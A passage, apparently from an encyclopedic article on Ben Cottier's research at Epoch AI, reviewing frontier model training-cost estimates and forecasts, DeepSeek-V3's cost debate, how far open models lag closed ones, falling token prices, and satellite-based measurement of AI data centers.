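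In Cottier's 2022 series, by contrast, compute was 87% of the combined cost of compute and salaries. Part of the difference is that the 2024 study counts equity as pay. Without equity, the staff share falls to 19–33%, still more than the 13% in the 2022 series. Most of the remaining difference comes from the 2024 study's lower estimates of compute costs. The 2022 series valued compute at rental prices and assumed more experiments, which gave $49 million for GPT-3's whole development. The 2024 study gives about $4 million for the hardware. Staff are therefore a larger share of a much smaller total, so the change does not show that AI companies had shifted their spending toward people.

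Even the broadest of these totals leaves out data center buildings, maintenance and operations staff, purchased training data, and interest on loans to buy hardware.

### The AI Index and the press

Stanford's *AI Index*, a yearly survey of the field, published the higher, cloud-price figures in its 2024 edition, before the paper came out. They are about twice the amortized costs on average. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), Epoch's summary of the study, Cottier and colleagues acknowledged that the cloud method overestimates the cost of many frontier models. A rental price includes the cloud company's profit, while large developers usually own their chips or negotiate private deals.

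David Meyer (2024) reported in the Fortune article *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put the cost of GPT-4 at "more than" $100 million. That figure could be consistent with the $40 million estimate, because the study's estimate for hardware over GPT-4's whole development is $90 million, and staff would bring the total above $100 million.

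The same article included an Epoch projection that the most expensive training run would cost $140 billion by 2030. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, called it "a naive extrapolation". Extending the paper's trend from GPT-4 gives about $16 billion at the start of 2030, roughly a ninth as much. Over seven years, small differences in the starting cost and growth rate lead to very large differences in the projected cost.

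### DeepSeek-V3 and the meaning of "training cost"

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model, DeepSeek-V3, that performed about as well as leading closed models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says training took 2.788 million GPU hours on NVIDIA H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed $2 per GPU hour. The programmer Simon Willison concluded that it was now possible to train a "frontier-class model" for less than $6 million.

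The $5.6 million covers only the official training run, priced at cloud rates. DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and experiments. Applying the 2024 paper's factor of 1.2 to 4 would put the compute cost of the whole development at $6.7 million to $22 million, with a median of $12 million. This is only an illustration, because the factor comes from older models by other developers.

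A researcher at Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated even the narrow figure, as some people suspected. The model uses 37 billion of its weights on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which requires about 3E+24 FLOP. That fits the reported chip-hours if the chips ran at about 23% of their theoretical speed. This rate is unimpressive, and the researcher was puzzled instead that the run had cost so much. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported number.

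The same Epoch researcher estimated that turning V3 into DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cost about another $1 million. DeepSeek later put the figure at $294,000, according to ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water*.

Other critics accepted the arithmetic but objected to how people interpreted it. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* estimates that pretraining experiments used 2 to 4 times the reported compute, and that a year of running the company cost closer to $500 million. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, compared citing the headline figure to quoting one item on a bill of materials as the price of the whole product. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, and estimated the total capital cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek and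 the hedge fund that owns it also used those servers for serving customers, other research and trading, so the total is not the cost of training one model.

DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million is a cost at cloud prices, so a fair comparison uses cloud prices for GPT-4 too. If GPT-4's cost at cloud prices was twice its amortized cost, as in the average case, it was about $80 million, or 14 times DeepSeek-V3's. That is a large saving in 21 months, but a much smaller gap than the one between $5.6 million and the $800 million it cost to buy GPT-4's hardware.

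Later evidence suggests that the paper's factor for experiments is too low, at least for a company's research as a whole. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. Total spending was therefore about 4 to 10 times that of the final runs. These totals differ somewhat from the paper's measure because they include basic research and unreleased models.

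### The forecast of a billion-dollar run

Cottier and colleagues forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They began with GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 and extended the trend for 3.8 years:

$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

Growth rates of 2.0x and 2.9x, the ends of the 90% confidence interval, give about $560 million and $2.3 billion. This range does not account for error in the GPT-4 estimate.

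Cottier and his coauthors expected that only a few large companies and governments could pay for frontier training runs. A small group might find it easier to coordinate on responsible development, which fits Cottier's 2022 proposal that leading developers talk privately about what to withhold. But the public would have less oversight of a powerful technology, and academics and the rest of society would have less say in it. The cost data are better evidence about who can pay than about coordination, which the study does not test. DeepSeek is only a partial exception, since it trained a strong model cheaply but owned a very expensive stock of chips.

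For a time, costs exceeded the forecast. Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent $490 million training Grok 4, released in July 2025, while the paper's trend implied about $300 million. In the 2023 study, Cottier had guessed $380 million for the most expensive run of 2025 (90% CI $55 million to $1.5 billion), which was also fairly close. The Grok 4 estimate is based on 246 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips, which Epoch inferred from xAI's often vague public statements. The paper's two methods, one using rental prices and the other using depreciation plus power, both give $490 million for this model.

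The record then appears to have stalled. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the most expensive training run in Epoch's database through July 2026, using amortized costs in 2023 dollars. The record is about ten times GPT-4's cost and still in the hundreds of millions, whereas the paper's trend had reached about $740 million by that month. With less than four weeks until 2027, the highest public estimate is about half of what the authors forecast. On the available evidence, the forecast has not come true by their measure, which is the amortized cost of a publicly announced model's final training run.

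Broader measures of cost passed $1 billion earlier. Applying the paper's median factor of 2.2 to Grok 4 gives about $1.1 billion of compute for its whole development, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was much further off in his forecasts for single runs. In August 2023 he expected models costing over $1 billion in 2024 and perhaps $10 billion in 2025.

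Epoch's database may be missing a more expensive run, since it covers only some models and leading companies rarely disclose what they spend. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, about ten times the cost of a billion-dollar training run.

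## Who keeps up with the frontier: open models, prices and data centers, 2023 to 2026

If only a few companies can pay for frontier training runs, it matters which companies those are, how soon others catch up, and what everyone else pays to use their models. Cottier worked on each of these subjects at Epoch AI, and since late 2025 has mostly studied AI data centers.

### Ranking the companies

Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, compared companies by their papers, citations, largest training runs, and how often developers of large language models adopted their techniques. They took 66,175 papers published between 2010 and June 2023 from OpenAlex, a free catalog of scholarly work. To avoid favoring old papers, they counted citations only in the year of publication and the three years after it. They also listed the known techniques used in the ten largest documented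 language models and traced each to the company that first published it.

Google and Microsoft had the most papers and the most citations overall, but OpenAI had the most citations per paper, averaging 125, compared with 91 for DeepMind, 56 for Meta, 43 for Google's other laboratories and 23 for Microsoft. Developers most often adopted Google's techniques, including the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. They adopted OpenAI's techniques about a third as often.

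Newcomers could catch up quickly in training compute. The compute used in Google's largest run grew about 10 million-fold in 11 years, or roughly 4x a year, while OpenAI's grew about a million-fold in six years, or roughly 10x a year. Anthropic, founded in 2021, had already trained Claude 2 with an estimated 4E+24 FLOP, a fifth of GPT-4's 2E+25. Meta had never trained a model with more than a sixth of the compute of the largest run at the time.

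Errors in the data can easily skew the figures for small companies. OpenAlex credited OpenAI with a reprint of AlexNet, a famous image-recognition paper written before OpenAI existed, but not with the GPT-3 paper. Cottier and colleagues removed the reprint and added 82 missing papers by hand, which doubled OpenAI's total and cut its yearly citations per author from 163 to 96.

Most Chinese companies had far fewer citations per author than Google or Microsoft, and the paper suggests a possible talent gap. It also warns that much Chinese research appears outside the venues OpenAlex covers, and that Chinese companies could quickly spend more on compute. The best open model in December 2026 is Chinese, which supports the warning more than the suggestion. The co-authors told policymakers to consider the capabilities and growth of frontier companies. But thirteen years of citations are a weak guide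 to growth, and Anthropic was too new to appear in the publication rankings.

### How far behind are open models?

In 2024 Cottier led an Epoch AI report, *How far behind are open models?*, which measured the gap between open and closed models in months. An open model's lag on a benchmark is the time from the date a closed model first scored as high to the open model's release. The report measured the lag in training compute the same way, using the number of operations instead of the score.

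The report put the lag at about a year on both measures. Cottier told TIME that the best open model was on par with closed ones, "but with a lag of about one year". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release.

An open model's lag in training compute can differ widely from its lag in ability. DeepSeek-V3 matched leading closed models a few months after their release, but it used only about a sixth of the training compute of GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. As training methods improve, a lag in compute becomes a poorer guide to a lag in ability.

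Most later estimates of the lag are shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several by Cottier's colleagues. One of these, Jaeho Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also estimated the lag in cybersecurity, and Semafor reported its estimate in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 LessWrong post with almost the same title as Cottier's report, separates public benchmarks from private ones. The most recent figure is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

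| Date | Source | What was compared | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Cottier's report | Benchmarks and training compute | About 12 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months |
| 2026 | *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| 2026 | *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
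| August 2026 | AISI, in Semafor | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General capability | About 3 months |

Part of the variation comes from the date on which the lag is measured. Raschka uses an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, a closed model reached the score of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days before Kimi's weights became public on November 4, 2026. By December 3 no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. For Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, the lag was 177 days.

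The choice of closed model matters even more. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind at its release, compared with the 16 months that TIME reported. OpenAI had released GPT-4o 71 days earlier, on May 13, 2024. Raschka's chart begins that month, so it may miss closed models that had already reached the same level. One candidate in Epoch's price data is GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, which had the same scores as Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Measured from GPT-4 Turbo, the lag is eight and a half months. The 16-month figure starts from the original GPT-4, which Llama beat on the science questions by 50% to 33%.

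Open models lag further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones, which suggests that public benchmarks make them look closer to the frontier than they are. Developers may train on public benchmark questions by accident, or tune their models to them. In cybersecurity, AISI observed some of its largest jumps in capability in April 2026, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The best open model in Barry's comparison was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out later. The three-month and six-month figures therefore describe different models as well as different skills. All these estimates use released models, so they leave out any that closed laboratories have built but not released.

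AISI values the cyber gap because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Six months may be a short time to prepare. In an Epoch test, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each.

### The 2022 predictions in hindsight

In the 2022 study of diffusion, Cottier gave a 70% chance that for five years there would be some developer within a year of the best results that wanted to spread capabilities on purpose. The forecast has a year left, and these lags support it so far. The evidence was weakest in 2024, when the lag was about a year and Llama 3.1 405B had taken longer than that to match GPT-4. Since then the lag has been comfortably under a year on every measure in the table, although only by a few months on private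 benchmarks.

Cottier also expected the leading developers to publish less (70%) and Google to publish fewer of its best language models openly (65%). Both forecasts look right. Three months later, OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4 without the model's size or training compute. Google also withheld the size of PaLM 2. In 2022 every developer in Cottier's case studies had published such details.

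The expectation that front-runners would stay more than two years ahead of most others is harder to judge, because it was about the ability to train the best model of the day. The lag of the best open model shows only how far behind the fastest followers are, and most organisations cannot train a comparable model. Read literally, the expectation probably holds. But it matters less than it seemed to in 2022, because an organisation that could never train such a model can now download one that is months behind.

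Cottier had also thought that the push for openness might fade after five years because the leaders would be too far ahead to copy. The evidence so far suggests otherwise. Z.ai, then called Zhipu.AI, helped make GLM-130B, which came out about two years after GPT-3. Z.ai's later model GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the leaders in cybersecurity, a field where open models do comparatively badly.

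### The falling price of a fixed ability

Downloading a model is only one way to use it. Most users pay a company for each token the model reads or writes, and in a 2025 data insight Cottier and others at Epoch AI measured how fast those prices had fallen. They fixed a score on a benchmark, such as GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond, and went through later models in order of release. Whenever a model scored at least as high and cost less than every earlier one that qualified, they added it to the list. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the listed prices:

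log₁₀(price) = a − b × years

The price falls by a factor of 10^b each year. For GPT-4's score on the science questions, the list starts in March 2023 with GPT-4 itself, at $37.50 per million tokens, and ends in December 2024 with Microsoft's small model Phi 4, at $0.12. The fitted decline is 40x a year. The two end prices alone give about 27x a year. The fitted rate is higher because the regression uses every model on the list and its line starts above GPT-4's actual price.

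Cottier and colleagues repeated this for six benchmarks and several scores on each. Prices fell by 9x to 900x a year, with a median of 50x. The slowest decline was for matching a mid-2023 version of GPT-3.5 at coding, and the fastest was for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. The 900x figure is extrapolated from seven months of data on four models, the minimum number the researchers accepted. The fastest declines all began after January 2024. The median is 200x when only data from after that month is included, but the researchers were unsure whether such rates would last.

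Price per token can mislead if newer models use more tokens to reach the same score. The researchers therefore checked six trends in the cost of a whole evaluation and found similar declines. In the trend with the largest discrepancy, cost fell 200x a year while price per token fell 400x. They left out reasoning models, which use many more tokens because they write out long chains of intermediate steps. This is the study's main weakness as a guide to the present, because much of the later progress came from reasoning models.

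Cottier returned to the spread between benchmarks in a comment on the LessWrong post *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference*, which tried to separate technical progress from other causes of falling prices. Cottier liked the idea but asked whether the author had tried more benchmarks, since Epoch had found "significant variation in slope". The author replied that they had also run the code on GPQA and two other tests. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a similar spread using a different measure, the expected cost of getting a correct answer. That cost fell 24.5x a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23x on a harder set, so a rate from one benchmark is a poor guide to the price of AI in general.

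Falling prices are compatible with the 2.4x yearly growth in the cost of frontier training runs. The price trend tracks the cost of a fixed level of ability, which falls as chips and methods improve. The training trend tracks the models that use the most compute at the time, whose developers spend the savings, and much more, on going further. Between March 2023 and December 2024, the price of GPT-4's score on the science questions fell by a factor of about 300, while at the 2.4x rate a frontier run would have become about 4.6 times as expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern in the cost of using models, where much of the recent progress on hard benchmarks required more expensive models even as any given score became cheaper to reach. A follower can therefore find last year's abilities easier to afford each year and still be less able to pay for the newest ones.

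### Measuring data centers from outside

Cottier collected the data for Epoch's data centers project with Yafah Edelman, Rohan Parekh and others. The team finds sites through news reports, satellite images and earlier research. It then combines images with permits and company statements to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

Analysts rely heavily on cooling equipment to estimate how much power a building can use, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. They identify chillers and cooling towers in the images and measure them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts a facility's total power at about 1.3 times that of its computing equipment. A one-gigawatt site uses as much electricity as around a million American homes.

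The estimates for single sites are rough. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch acknowledges that true cooling capacity can be twice or half its estimate, depending on fan speed. It also expects to miss obscure sites and many small ones (below 100 megawatts), which could add up to a lot of compute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's public method lacks detail on how to analyse the images, which makes the work harder for others to repeat. In September 2026, Epoch's project covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

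Epoch AI summarises the main results as follows:

| Measure | Estimate | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Record computing capacity at one site | Doubles every 7 months | June 2026 |
| Record power capacity at one site | Doubles every 10 months | September 2026 |
| Up-front cost of a one-gigawatt site | $38 billion | May 2026 |
| Yearly operating cost of a one-gigawatt site | $0.9 billion | May 2026 |
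| Huawei's Horinger site, compared with the largest | 7% of its computing capacity | November 2026 |

Computing capacity that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3x a year, and power that doubles every ten months grows about 2.3x. If the two trends describe broadly the same sites, computing capacity per watt at the record sites has grown about 1.4x a year, as expected when newer chips do more with the same electricity. The $38 billion is almost 50 times the cost of GPT-4's hardware, although it also pays for the building.

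Cottier compared Horinger, a data center in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At the seven-month doubling rate, Horinger's capacity, at 7% of the record, is about 27 months behind. The record was at that level around the launch of Colossus 1 in August 2024. Chinese open models, by contrast, were only months behind the closed frontier. So a company can stay close to the leaders in ability with much less computing capacity, at least for now. National totals are also lopsided. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in the November 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

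### The forecast of a one-gigawatt training run

The 2024 cost study also estimated that the power needed for frontier training runs was growing 2.2x a year, and forecast a one-gigawatt run in 2028. The record power capacity of a single site has since grown at almost the same rate, about 2.3x a year, and data centers large enough for that run should be ready in time. Cottier and Venkat Somala found in November 2025 that several companies planned to reach one gigawatt less than two years after starting construction. Progress was slower than the largest plans suggest. In April 2026, OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 gigawatts in operation, out of more than 9 projected by 2029.

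However, a site's capacity can differ from the power used by one training run. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometres, and have a common operator or hardware owner. The buildings need not be networked with each other, and the owner may use them to run experiments or serve customers. Final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so a company with a one-gigawatt site may well never use all of it to train one model. A developer could also spread a run over several sites. The site data make the 2028 forecast more plausible but don't test it directly.

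The project strengthens an argument Cottier made in 2022, that compute is the easiest input to AI to control. A site large enough for frontier training has cooling equipment that satellites can photograph, and often permits that anyone can read. A government with inspectors could learn much more than Epoch can. But 56% of the world's AI compute is still missing from Epoch's map, and oversight of large sites covers only the developers who train there. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can run it on far smaller machines. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.
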